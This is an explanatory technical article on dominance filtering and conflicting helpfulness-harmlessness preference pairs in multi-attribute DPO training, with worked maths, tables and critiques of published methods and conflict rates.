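# Dominance filtering and the synthesis of non-conflicting preference pairs for multi-attribute alignment

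## What is a conflicting preference pair, and when does one response dominate another?

Dominance filtering is a way of selecting data for training language models on several goals at once. Developers teach a model what people want largely through preference pairs, each of which contains a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better response. Some datasets label each pair separately for each quality, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and these labels often conflict. A dominance filter keeps a pair only if the response marked as better is at least as good as the other on every quality and better on at least one. Filtering shrinks the dataset, so researchers have also tried to build new pairs that meet this condition. They sample more responses from a model and compare them, or have a model write a response that is better than both responses in a conflicting pair.

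Papers mostly call these qualities objectives. "Attribute" is clearer, because the labels describe a property of a response, whatever anyone is trying to optimise.

### Preference pairs and DPO

The response that the label marks as better is the chosen response, $y_w$, and the other is the rejected response, $y_l$. The usual statistical account of such labels is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a labeller choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

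$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being labeled as preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers train it to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible, and it can then score responses that no person has compared. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty with strength $\beta$ keeps the language model close to a frozen starting copy, the reference model, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. This procedure takes a lot of compute. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*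 (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that PPO, a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage, needs a "critic" model in addition to the others.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) dispenses with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF goal has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Turned round, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. It equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, where $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, which leaves a margin

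$$z = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]$$

and the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(z).$$

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so $z = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting, and training has made the chosen response ten times as probable as before and the rejected one a tenth as probable. Then $z$ is 0.46, and the loss has fallen only to 0.49. Swapping the label only changes the sign of $z$.

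A model trained this way can also be used as a reward model. Its scaled log-ratio, the implicit reward, can rank responses to the same prompt but not responses to different prompts, because the term that cancelled differs between prompts.

### Conflict and dominance

A single preference label does not record the reasons for the preference. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to synthesise methamphetamine. A detailed, step-by-step answer counts as helpful because it is accurate and thorough, but it also counts as extremely harmful. Compared with a refusal, it is better on helpfulness and worse on harmlessness, and any single label for the pair can record only one of those facts.

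When two responses are scored on each attribute, one *dominates* the other if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The pair *conflicts* if each response is better than the other on some attribute. Otherwise, the two tie on every attribute. A pair that doesn't conflict is *consistent*.

Strict dominance does not allow ties, so the winner must be better on every attribute. When people rate responses in whole numbers from 0 to 4, ties are common, and the strict rule discards pairs that the ordinary rule keeps. Reward models output decimals that almost never tie, so the two rules give nearly identical results. Each added attribute makes strict dominance harder to achieve, because the winner must be better on that attribute too.

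Take four responses to one prompt, with scores for helpfulness and harmlessness in that order, higher being better:

- a = (8, 3), a detailed answer with some dangerous advice in it
- b = (4, 9), a cautious answer with little content
- c = (9, 10), a detailed and safe answer
- d = (3, 2), an answer that is both vague and risky

Four responses make six pairs.

| Pair | Lead in helpfulness | Lead in harmlessness | Dominance filter |
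|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | +4 | −6 | drops it (conflict) |
| a over d | +5 | +1 | keeps it |
| b over d | +1 | +7 | keeps it |
| c over a | +1 | +7 | keeps it |
| c over b | +5 | +1 | keeps it |
| c over d | +6 | +8 | keeps it |

The filter keeps five of the six pairs, and in each of these one response strictly dominates the other. But keeping any pairs for this prompt depends on having c and d. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, and if those are a and b, the filter removes the prompt from training.

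The dominance test does not depend on the size of a lead. Response a dominates d but leads by only one point on harmlessness, so a two-point error in scoring either response would turn the pair into a conflict. This matters in practice because the scores often come from reward models.

A dominance filter also depends on the direction of the label. Suppose a dataset marks d as chosen over a, but both attributes favor a. The pair is consistent because the attributes agree with each other, but the filter drops it unless someone swaps the chosen and rejected responses. The number of pairs that fail the filter can therefore exceed the number of conflicting pairs.

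### Weight vectors and the Pareto front

Choosing between a and b requires knowing how much each attribute matters. We can express this as a weight vector, a set of non-negative numbers that sum to one. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, a scores $3 + 5w$ and b scores $9 - 5w$. The scores are equal at $w = 0.6$, so a is the better choice when $w$ is higher and b is better when it is lower.

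Response c scores $10 - w$, which is higher than the other three scores at every weight. In general, if one response strictly dominates another, it scores higher under every weight vector. A pair conflicts exactly when two people with different weights could rank its responses in opposite orders.

The Pareto front of a set contains the members that no other member dominates. Among a, b and d, the front consists of a and b. If c is added, the front is c alone. So an unchanged response can drop off the front when a response that dominates it is added to the set.

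In research on training, the points on the front are usually whole models, each plotted by its average score on every attribute. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, describe the aim as a set of models, one per weight vector, from which users can pick the one that suits them. Researchers compare two methods by plotting each method's curve and seeing which lies further out. Neither curve is the true front. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, note that better data, algorithms or settings could always move the curve, so optimality is meaningful only relative to what a given training procedure can reach.

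### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The literature on conflicting pairs uses the vocabulary of Pareto optimality loosely, and three different claims hide under it.

The weakest condition is that a response dominates one particular other response. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this relation. It defines "reward consistency" as the chosen response having a higher reward than the rejected one on every attribute, which is strict dominance within a pair. Response a meets this condition against d, even though a is a poor answer for anyone who cares much about harm.

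A stricter condition is that a response beats both sides of a conflicting pair on every attribute, as c beats a and b. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls such a response "Pareto-optimal" and has a model write it. The term is too strong, because a response can beat those two and still be dominated by another that the model could have produced. For example, a response scored (10, 10) would dominate c.

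A response is Pareto-optimal in the ordinary sense if no attainable response dominates it. This neither follows from beating both sides of a pair nor implies it. For example, if a, b and d were the only responses a model could produce, a and b would both be Pareto-optimal, though neither would beat the other. Researchers can't establish Pareto optimality experimentally for free text, because they can't list every possible response. They can check whether a response dominates particular others, but only as reliably as the scores allow.

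### Where the labels come from

Five public datasets recur in the experiments, and two of them, including BeaverTails, concern safety. To build BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues took questions written to provoke harmful answers and generated several answers to each with a small model, Alpaca-7B. Crowdworkers then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The larger release has 361,903 comparisons on each attribute. By rule, any answer the annotators had classed as harmless ranks above any harmful one. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness comparisons. Guessing would give about 50%, so some of the conflicts in this dataset are probably noise.

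A year later, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) followed with a sibling project, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, which combined human and AI annotation to label 166,800 pairs. The labels again include separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and add a single overall preference that trades the two off. The "BeaverTails-10k" dataset on which Li and colleagues train is a download titled PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, so the names of the two datasets overlap in practice.

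The other three datasets are about the quality of answers in general. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators in the United States rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (the amount of detail). Annotators rated each response by itself, so anyone who wants preference pairs has to derive them from the ratings. Li and colleagues derive pairs from the correctness and verbosity ratings and delete every pair with a tie on either, so dominance and strict dominance are equivalent for the pairs that remain.

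The successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), keeps the five attributes and the scale. It contains two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, and at least three people rated each response. Harmlessness is not among the attributes, so a study of conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness on HelpSteer2 has to get its harmlessness scores from a reward model. How often attributes conflict also depends on which ones are compared. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 and should seldom favor different responses, while the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity is only 0.06.

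UltraFeedback has no human labels. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered about 64,000 instructions, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

### Training on several attributes at once

Filtering is one way to handle conflicting labels. The alternative is to keep every pair and use a weight vector to resolve the conflicts, and there are four common ways to do this.

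The simplest method, *loss weighting*, computes a DPO loss for each attribute from that attribute's labels and trains one model on the weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i \mathcal{L}_i$.

*DPO soups* train a separate DPO model for each attribute, all from the same starting point, and then average the models' parameters using the weight vector. The idea comes from Rame and colleagues, who worked with reinforcement learning and found that models with the same starting point stay close enough for their average to work as a model.

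*MODPO*, the method of Zhou and colleagues, trains on the labels of one attribute, $k$, and brings in the others through reward models. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{z - m}{w_k}\right), \qquad m = \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\big[r_j(x,y_w) - r_j(x,y_l)\big],$$

so the other attributes set a handicap $m$ that the margin $z$ has to overcome. If the scores of a and b were true rewards and the weights were equal, the ideal margin for a over b would be $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 6 = -1$, a slight lean towards b.

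*MOD* (multi-objective decoding) combines models while generating text. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) run one model per attribute side by side and choose each next token (a word or piece of a word) by multiplying the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its attribute's weight. For complete responses, the rescaled product is the exact solution to the RLHF objective with weighted rewards, provided the models share a reference model and a value of $\beta$. Choosing token by token only approximates this solution. Averaging the models' parameters has no such guarantee, and Shi and colleagues prove that it may be unable to produce the best model for a given weighting.

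The methods also differ in how much training and memory they need. Loss weighting and MODPO need a new training run for every weight vector, so a front with six weight vectors takes six runs, and MODPO also needs reward models. For two attributes, DPO soups and MOD need two runs for any number of weight vectors, but MOD must keep both models in memory during generation.

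## Why would conflicting pairs harm preference training?

The usual argument against conflicting pairs is that they pull a model in two directions at once. Li and colleagues write that when each response in a pair is better on a different attribute, the DPO losses for the two attributes are exact opposites, $\mathcal{L}_1 = -\mathcal{L}_2$, so loss weighting produces contradictory updates and the model learns neither attribute well. This equation is wrong, and correcting it changes the explanation of how conflicting pairs affect training.

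### A conflicting pair acts as a soft label

Let $y_1$ be the response that attribute 1 prefers, $y_2$ the response that attribute 2 prefers, and $z$ the DPO margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$. Swapping the label flips the sign of $z$, so the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = -\log\sigma(-z).$$

Both losses are positive at every value of $z$, so neither can be the negative of the other. At the start of training, both equal 0.69.

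The slopes do have opposite signs. As $z$ rises, $\mathcal{L}_1$ falls and $\mathcal{L}_2$ rises, but the two slopes are equally steep only at $z = 0$. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2 = 1 - w_1$, the slope of the weighted sum is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\big(w_1\mathcal{L}_1 + w_2\mathcal{L}_2\big) = -w_1\big(1-\sigma(z)\big) + w_2\,\sigma(z) = \sigma(z) - w_1.$$

It is zero where $\sigma(z) = w_1$, which gives a single minimum at

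$$z = \log\frac{w_1}{w_2}.$$

The weighted sum of the two losses has a finite target. At equal weights the target is $z = 0$, where the trained model has the same odds between the two responses as the reference model. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2 it is $z = 1.39$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that means multiplying the odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ by about a million, though this is an increase of only about 7% per token when spread over 200 tokens. If the losses were opposites, the weighted sum would be $(w_1 - w_2)\mathcal{L}_1$, which would give no gradient at equal weights and would otherwise push $z$ without limit toward the response the heavier attribute prefers.

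So a conflicting pair works as a soft label, which puts probability $w_1$ on $y_1$ and $w_2$ on $y_2$ instead of putting it all on one response. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses conservative DPO, which uses soft labels deliberately for datasets in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong. Its loss is $1-\varepsilon$ times the loss for the recorded label plus $\varepsilon$ times the loss for the reversed label. Setting $\varepsilon = w_2$ gives the weighted loss on a conflicting pair.

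Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, study the same technique under its older name, label smoothing. They show that the gradient on a pair is proportional to $1 - p - \alpha$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the recorded label and $\alpha$ is the amount of smoothing. With $\alpha = w_2$, this is $w_1 - \sigma(z)$, the slope above with its sign reversed. They also trained models of 7 and 15 billion parameters with smoothing that varied with the reliability of the model's predictions. The results were competitive with ordinary DPO, so soft labels evidently do not harm training in themselves.

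Consistent pairs can also cause problems, because their loss, $-\log\sigma(z)$, keeps falling as the margin $z$ grows, and no finite margin minimizes it. According to *Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation*, DPO's implicit rewards do tend towards infinite size in practice, and this often ruins the model. Under loss weighting, a conflicting pair counteracts this by reducing the margin once it exceeds $\log(w_1/w_2)$.

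Since opposite losses can't explain the harm, it must have another cause, possibly wasted data. When the attributes have equal weights, the gradient on a conflicting pair is the same whichever attribute prefers which response. The labels therefore have no effect, and the pair only holds the model near the reference.

Conflicting pairs may also do harm because some of the conflicts are labelling errors. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that conservative DPO is biased because its soft target is too close to the middle when the true preference is clear and the reversed label is a mistake. Their loss subtracts the reversed-label term where the conservative loss adds it. In tests on film-review sentiment and Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, it was more robust to noisy labels than ordinary DPO and conservative DPO. A target between two attributes is reasonable when they really disagree, but it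 discards a preference they share if one label is a mistake. BeaverTails probably contains many conflicts of both kinds, since agreement among its crowdworkers was low.

### The soft label ignores the size of each difference

Loss weighting also discards something that matters for trade-offs. Let $\Delta r_1$ and $\Delta r_2$ be the reward of $y_1$ minus the reward of $y_2$ on each attribute. Zhou and colleagues apply the exact solution of the RLHF problem to a weighted sum of rewards, and for two attributes this gives the best model a margin of

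$$z^* = w_1\,\Delta r_1 + w_2\,\Delta r_2.$$

Suppose $y_1$ is better by 2 on attribute 1 and worse by 1 on attribute 2, so $\Delta r_1 = 2$ and $\Delta r_2 = -1$. The table compares $z^*$ with the margin at which loss weighting settles. The third column assumes one label per attribute, and the last assumes many labels from people who follow the Bradley-Terry model. These people would choose $y_1$ 88% of the time on attribute 1 and 27% on attribute 2, so loss weighting settles where $\sigma(z)$ equals the weighted average of those two percentages.

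| $w_1$ | Best margin, $z^*$ | Loss weighting, one label each | Loss weighting, many labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −1.39 | −0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.41 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | no limit | 2.00 |

The near-match at a weight of 0.8 is a coincidence. At 0.4, the best model favors $y_1$, but loss weighting with single labels favors $y_2$. A single label records which response won but not by how much, so loss weighting always switches between the responses at a weight of one half, regardless of the rewards, when it should switch at one third here.

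Datasets usually have one label per attribute for each pair, but a model generalises between similar pairs, so real training probably falls between the last two columns. MODPO makes better use of the same pair because it takes the size of the difference on attribute 2 from a reward model. With many labels on attribute 1 and an accurate reward model for attribute 2, MODPO's loss is lowest exactly at $z^*$. Much of the damage blamed on conflicting pairs is therefore specific to loss weighting.

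Loss weighting has another weakness that appears only with many pairs. On a single conflicting pair, the gradients of the two attributes point in exactly opposite directions, so no update lowers both losses. Summed over a batch, the two gradients are usually not exactly opposite, and some update may lower both losses. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) points out that the weighted sum can miss such an update. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are $(1, 0)$ for attribute 1 and $(-3, 1)$ for attribute 2. Their equal-weight average is $(-1, 0.5)$, and a small step against this average raises the first loss. A small step against $(1, 4)$ would have lowered both. The paper keeps every pair and corrects the combined gradient, capping the correction so that it does not override the user's weights.

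Zhou and colleagues suggest a more mundane reason why loss weighting does worse than MODPO: it learns from two noisy sets of labels at the same time, while MODPO learns from them in stages.

### What the reward-consistency lemma proves

Xu and colleagues make a different theoretical case for filtering, based on MODPO and a related method. Their Lemma 1 compares two gradients for one pair labelled by attribute 1. $G_1$ is the gradient when only attribute 1 counts, and $G_{1+2}$ is the gradient when both do. Attribute 2 adds the difference, $\Delta G_2 = G_{1+2} - G_1$. According to the lemma, $G_1 \cdot \Delta G_2 \geq 0$ if and only if the pair is reward-consistent, the paper's term for strict dominance.

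The proof is short. For two attributes, the MODPO handicap is $m = w_2\,\Delta r_2$, where $\Delta r_2$ is now the chosen response's lead on attribute 2. The gradient of the loss on the pair is

$$-\frac{\beta}{w_1}\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{m - z}{w_1}\right)\Big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\Big].$$

The bracket is the direction that makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Attribute 2 enters only through $m$, inside the factor $\sigma$, which is always between 0 and 1. Setting $m = 0$ gives $G_1$. If the chosen response is also better on attribute 2, $m$ is positive, the factor grows, and $\Delta G_2$ points the same way as $G_1$. If it is worse, the factor shrinks and $\Delta G_2$ points the other way.

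At the start of training with equal weights, the factor is 0.50 when the responses tie on attribute 2, 0.73 when the chosen response leads by 1, 0.27 when it trails by 1, and 0.05 when it trails by 3. The factor never reaches zero or changes sign, so an inconsistent pair gets less weight, but every update on it still favours the response that scores higher on attribute 1. "Conflict" in the lemma therefore means that attribute 2 slows down training on the pair. With loss weighting, however, the gradient does reverse once the margin passes the soft target.

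On this reading, the lemma is a rather weak argument for a filter. Xu and colleagues note that MODPO already gives consistent pairs more weight and inconsistent pairs less. This has a similar effect to filtering, but it is gradual and takes into account how far the chosen response trails.

The lemma also holds only if $G_1$ includes the factor $1/w_1$ from the MODPO loss, a condition its wording omits. If $G_1$ is the ordinary DPO gradient, the combined gradient at the start of training with equal weights is larger than $G_1$ unless the chosen response trails by more than about 1.1, so mildly inconsistent pairs also pass the test.

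With three attributes, the gradient can also grow for inconsistent pairs, although the paper's appendix concludes that it grows only for reward-consistent ones. In this case, $m$ is $w_2\,\Delta r_2 + w_3\,\Delta r_3$, and whether the gradient grows depends only on this sum. Suppose attributes 2 and 3 have equal weights and the chosen response leads by 3 on one and trails by 1 on the other. The sum is positive, so the gradient grows, although the pair is inconsistent.

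### Do consistent pairs guarantee improvement on every attribute?

Xu and colleagues' abstract describes reward consistency as "ensuring improvement across all objectives during optimization". This does not follow from the lemma, for two reasons.

The lemma concerns one pair at a time, but all of a model's behaviour depends on the same parameters. An update on a consistent pair about cooking can still change how the model answers a question about explosives, so checking pairs one by one can't rule out interference between attributes. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) found such interference inside reward models. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than models trained on only one of them. The two attributes shared a substantial fraction of their neurons, and neurons that promoted one attribute often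 suppressed the other.

The other gap is between the margin and the model's output. A DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, but both can become less probable in the process. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the chosen response's probability during successful training "likelihood displacement", and shows that it can be severe even when the training data is a single prompt with one-token responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a general tendency of DPO to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. The probability they lose goes to other responses, which nobody has scored on either attribute. Displacement is sometimes harmless, but it means that training on a chosen response that is better on both attributes doesn't guarantee a model that is better on both.

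So whether consistent pairs help has to be tested. In a pilot experiment by Xu and colleagues, a model trained only on consistent pairs improved on both harmlessness and helpfulness, but it gained far less helpfulness than a model trained on all the pairs.

### Raising the share of conflicts

The most direct evidence of harm is a controlled experiment by Li and colleagues. They drew equal-sized subsets from each dataset in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They then trained models on each subset under a range of weight vectors, scored the responses with standard public reward models, and plotted the resulting fronts.

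They used two methods, DPO soups and MODPO, and two datasets, BeaverTails (helpfulness and harmlessness) and HelpSteer (correctness and verbosity). These runs started from Alpaca-7B. They then repeated the DPO soups experiment on BeaverTails with LLaMA-2-7B, which they had first fine-tuned on the dataset's responses.

The fronts fell as the share of conflicting pairs rose, for both methods and both datasets. Scores averaged over the weight vectors dropped on all four attributes, more for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. With DPO soups at 90% conflicts, preference training barely moved the front from the starting model's score. LLaMA-2-7B scored higher than Alpaca-7B throughout, but its front fell in the same way.

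Reducing conflicts also had a drawback in the experiment. The fronts were higher but shorter, meaning that changing the weights moved the scores over a narrower range. Li and colleagues conjecture that controlling the conflict ratio makes the data less varied and so keeps the model from reaching high scores on a single attribute. A simpler possibility is that the model learns from conflicting pairs how the attributes differ.

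Three features of the design limit what one can conclude:

- It did not include loss weighting, the method for which Li and colleagues gave their $\mathcal{L}_1 = -\mathcal{L}_2$ argument.
- The subsets were equal in size but not necessarily in content. In BeaverTails, pairs that set a detailed harmful answer against a refusal tend to conflict, so a subset with few conflicts probably contains different kinds of questions and answers too.
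- Li and colleagues *replaced* conflicting pairs with consistent ones. A dominance filter deletes conflicting pairs and puts nothing in their place.

At the start of training with equal weights, the two attributes' gradients cancel on every conflicting pair, so a subset of 1,000 pairs with 90% conflicts gives the same total gradient as its 100 consistent pairs alone. The experiment therefore held the number of pairs constant while the usable signal fell by up to 90%. It shows that a consistent pair is more useful than a conflicting one, but not that 100 consistent pairs are more useful than the same 100 plus 900 conflicting ones, which is the comparison needed to decide whether to filter.

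### Why DPO soups suffers

The fall in the DPO soups fronts is puzzling at first, because each model is trained only on its own attribute's labels, so no training run includes contradictory labels for the same pair.

The contradiction returns when the models are averaged. Both start from the same parameters, and training changes them by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. The averaged model has the change $w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2$. For small changes, the margin on a pair is roughly proportional to the change in the parameters, so

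$$z_{\text{soup}} \approx w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the margins of the two separate models. On a consistent pair, both models might reach a margin of 3, and then their average is 3 at every weight. On a conflicting pair they might reach 3 and −3. The average is 0 at equal weights, which puts the merged model back at the reference model's odds. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2 it is 1.8. If nearly all pairs conflict, most of what the two models learned cancels, and this fits the result at 90%.

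Conflicting pairs harm *single-attribute* models differently. When the more helpful response in a pair is usually the more harmful one, training for helpfulness makes the model more harmful, even though the labels are consistent. Conflicts can therefore lower the average harmlessness along a front without any cancellation.

Research on model merging gives some support to the cancellation account. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists opposing updates to the same parameter as one of three main causes of interference. The other two are updates of very different sizes and small, meaningless changes that add up to noise.

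But cancellation is probably only part of the explanation. If every pair moved the parameters equally far, in a direction unrelated to the other pairs' directions, the cosine similarity between $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ would be about $1 - 2c$, where $c$ is the share of conflicts. It would fall from 1 with no conflicts to −0.8 at 90%. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) measured this similarity for helpfulness and harmlessness updates and found it consistently positive, though moderate, so the two updates partly overlapped. Combining them reduced performance on either attribute only slightly. The obvious test would be to measure the similarity for Li and colleagues' subsets, which they do not report.

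Merging can also fail when the updates do not oppose each other. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) studied merges of a model fine-tuned to recognise harm with one fine-tuned to refuse. The updates did not point in opposing directions, but the merged models still failed to balance the two behaviours.

### Does the conflict rate predict the outcome?

If conflicts stop a model from improving on two attributes, the share of conflicting pairs should predict where MODPO succeeds. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested this by pairing helpfulness with each of seven other attributes. They trained MODPO models at several weights and checked whether each model beat its reference model on both attributes.

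On HelpSteer, which has human ratings, the prediction held up well. Correctness conflicted with helpfulness on 3% of pairs, and coherence conflicted with it on 7%. For each of these attributes, the models improved on both it and helpfulness at every weight. Complexity conflicted with helpfulness on 20% of pairs, and the models improved on both at two of the five weights. Verbosity conflicted with helpfulness on 23% of pairs when longer answers counted as better, and the models improved on both at one weight. When shorter answers counted as better, the conflict rate was 77%, and the models didn't improve on both at any weight.

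The prediction failed on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. Honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness each conflicted with helpfulness on only 16% to 19% of pairs, yet no model improved on both attributes, and the second attribute got worse at every weight.

Much of this failure seems to come from how the models generated text. The UltraFeedback models produced long, repetitive answers, averaging up to about 970 words, and in the worst cases over 95% of answers repeated some four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with controls on repetition, the scores on both attributes rose by 0.10 to 0.15, a large change given that the HelpSteer models typically gained less than 0.1. They could not tell whether the new answers were better or the reward model simply penalises repetition. Li and colleagues' fronts are also based on reward-model scores, so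 length and repetition could have affected them too.

Tsoi and Dönmez also varied the conflicts directly by keeping the helpfulness pairs fixed and retraining only the reward model for the second attribute, on either the conflicting or the consistent pairs. For instruction-following on UltraFeedback, the conflicting pairs brought the models close to a trade-off between the attributes but did not produce one. These were single runs on subsets that differed in size and content, and Tsoi and Dönmez treat the result as descriptive. They conclude that the conflict rate alone does not decide the outcome. They had also measured whether the reference model's better answers on one attribute tended to be its better answers on the other. This correlation also fitted the HelpSteer results well, but it was high for all three UltraFeedback attributes, although joint improvement never occurred on that dataset.

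## How much data does a dominance filter discard?

Published figures for the share of preference pairs that fail a dominance filter or contain a conflict range from 12% to 60%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers treat ties, which judgements they compare, and who supplies the scores.

### The filter step by step

1. Score both responses on each attribute $i$. The scores can be human ratings, ratings from a language model or the outputs of reward models.
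2. Subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score to get a lead, $d_i$, on each attribute.
3. Decide what a tie ($d_i = 0$) means. One option is to delete any pair with a tie before testing it. The other is to leave ties in and let the dominance rule deal with them.
4. Test the leads for ordinary dominance, which allows ties, or for strict dominance, which does not.
5. If the scores are noisy, require a margin, so that each $d_i$ must exceed some threshold $m$.
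6. Keep the pair if it passes. If the rejected response dominates the chosen one, either drop the pair or swap the labels.

Xu and colleagues use the strict rule and do not swap labels. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) adds more conditions. It scores responses on one specific criterion and on overall quality, and the chosen response must lead on both. The lead in overall quality must also fall between a minimum and a maximum, because tiny gaps are often noise and pairs with huge gaps are trivial. The method also sets a minimum quality for the chosen response and caps the number of pairs in which any one response can appear.

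As attributes are added, a margin discards a larger share of the pairs that would otherwise pass the filter. Suppose the leads on different attributes are independent and normally distributed, and the filter requires a lead of half a standard deviation on each. With two attributes it keeps 19% of pairs, compared with 50% without a margin. With five it keeps 0.6%, compared with 6.25%. The benefit may be modest. When Xu and colleagues added a minimum reward gap of 0.2 to pairs built by resampling, the average of their harmlessness and helpfulness scores rose from 71.4 to 72.2. Requiring a minimum reward for the chosen response, instead of a minimum gap, lowered the average to 70.8.

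### Ties change the answer

If two responses each get one of five scores at random, they tie on that attribute a fifth of the time. Real ratings cluster more tightly, which makes ties more common. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report an average coherence of 3.63 out of 4. If three quarters of the responses scored 4, more than half of all pairs would tie on coherence, and a filter requiring strict dominance on all five attributes would discard all of those pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) points out that in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 also frequently gave the chosen and rejected responses identical scores.

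The table shows what happens to pairs whose scores are random whole numbers from 1 to 5, with no relation between the attributes.

| Outcome for a pair | Two attributes | Five attributes |
|---|---|---|
| One response strictly dominates | 32% | 2.0% |
| One response dominates, with at least one tie | 32% | 13.4% |
| The attributes conflict | 32% | 84.5% |
| The responses tie on everything | 4% | 0.03% |

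With two attributes, the ordinary rule keeps twice as many pairs as the strict one. Conflicting pairs make up 32% of all pairs, but 50% of the pairs that have no tie.

The effect was even larger in a reinforcement learning experiment. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the length of its reasoning. They looked for dominance among the four responses to each prompt, counting only comparisons that included a response removed by an earlier filter. The ordinary rule found 52,421 usable comparisons and the strict rule found 6,374. In the other 46,047, the responses tied on correctness (29,229) or on length (16,818). Besides coarse ratings, the length reward itself causes ties, because it stops rising at 512 words and so gives all longer reasoning the same score. A model trained with the ordinary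 rule got 65.0% of a tool-use test right, compared with 63.5% for the strict rule, though each figure comes from a single run.

The ordinary rule also has a drawback, because rounding can hide a conflict. Suppose the true qualities of two responses are (2.4, 3.4) and (3.4, 2.6). They conflict, but a rater who rounds to whole numbers gives them (2, 3) and (3, 3), so the second dominates.

### What the published rates count

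Four datasets have published rates. Li and colleagues report the rates for BeaverTails and HelpSteer, and Xu and colleagues report the rate for HelpSteer2. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the rate for UltraFeedback in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*.

| Dataset | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 53.83% | Helpfulness and harmlessness labels favor different responses |
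| HelpSteer | 11.86%, 15.89%, 17.94% | Any disagreement among three, four or five attributes |
| HelpSteer2 | about 60% | The chosen response is not better on both helpfulness and harmlessness |
| UltraFeedback | nearly 30% | An attribute contradicts the overall preference |

It would be a mistake to rank the datasets by these numbers.

The HelpSteer rates look low partly because of ties. Tsoi and Dönmez found a 23% conflict rate between helpfulness and verbosity, which is higher than the 17.94% Li and colleagues found for all five attributes. This couldn't happen on the same set of pairs, because the five attributes include those two and adding attributes can't remove a conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez must have left ties out, because their rates for the two directions of verbosity, 23% and 77%, add up to 100%. Li and colleagues probably left ties in the denominator. Their formal definition gives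 each attribute one of two labels, so it doesn't allow for ties.

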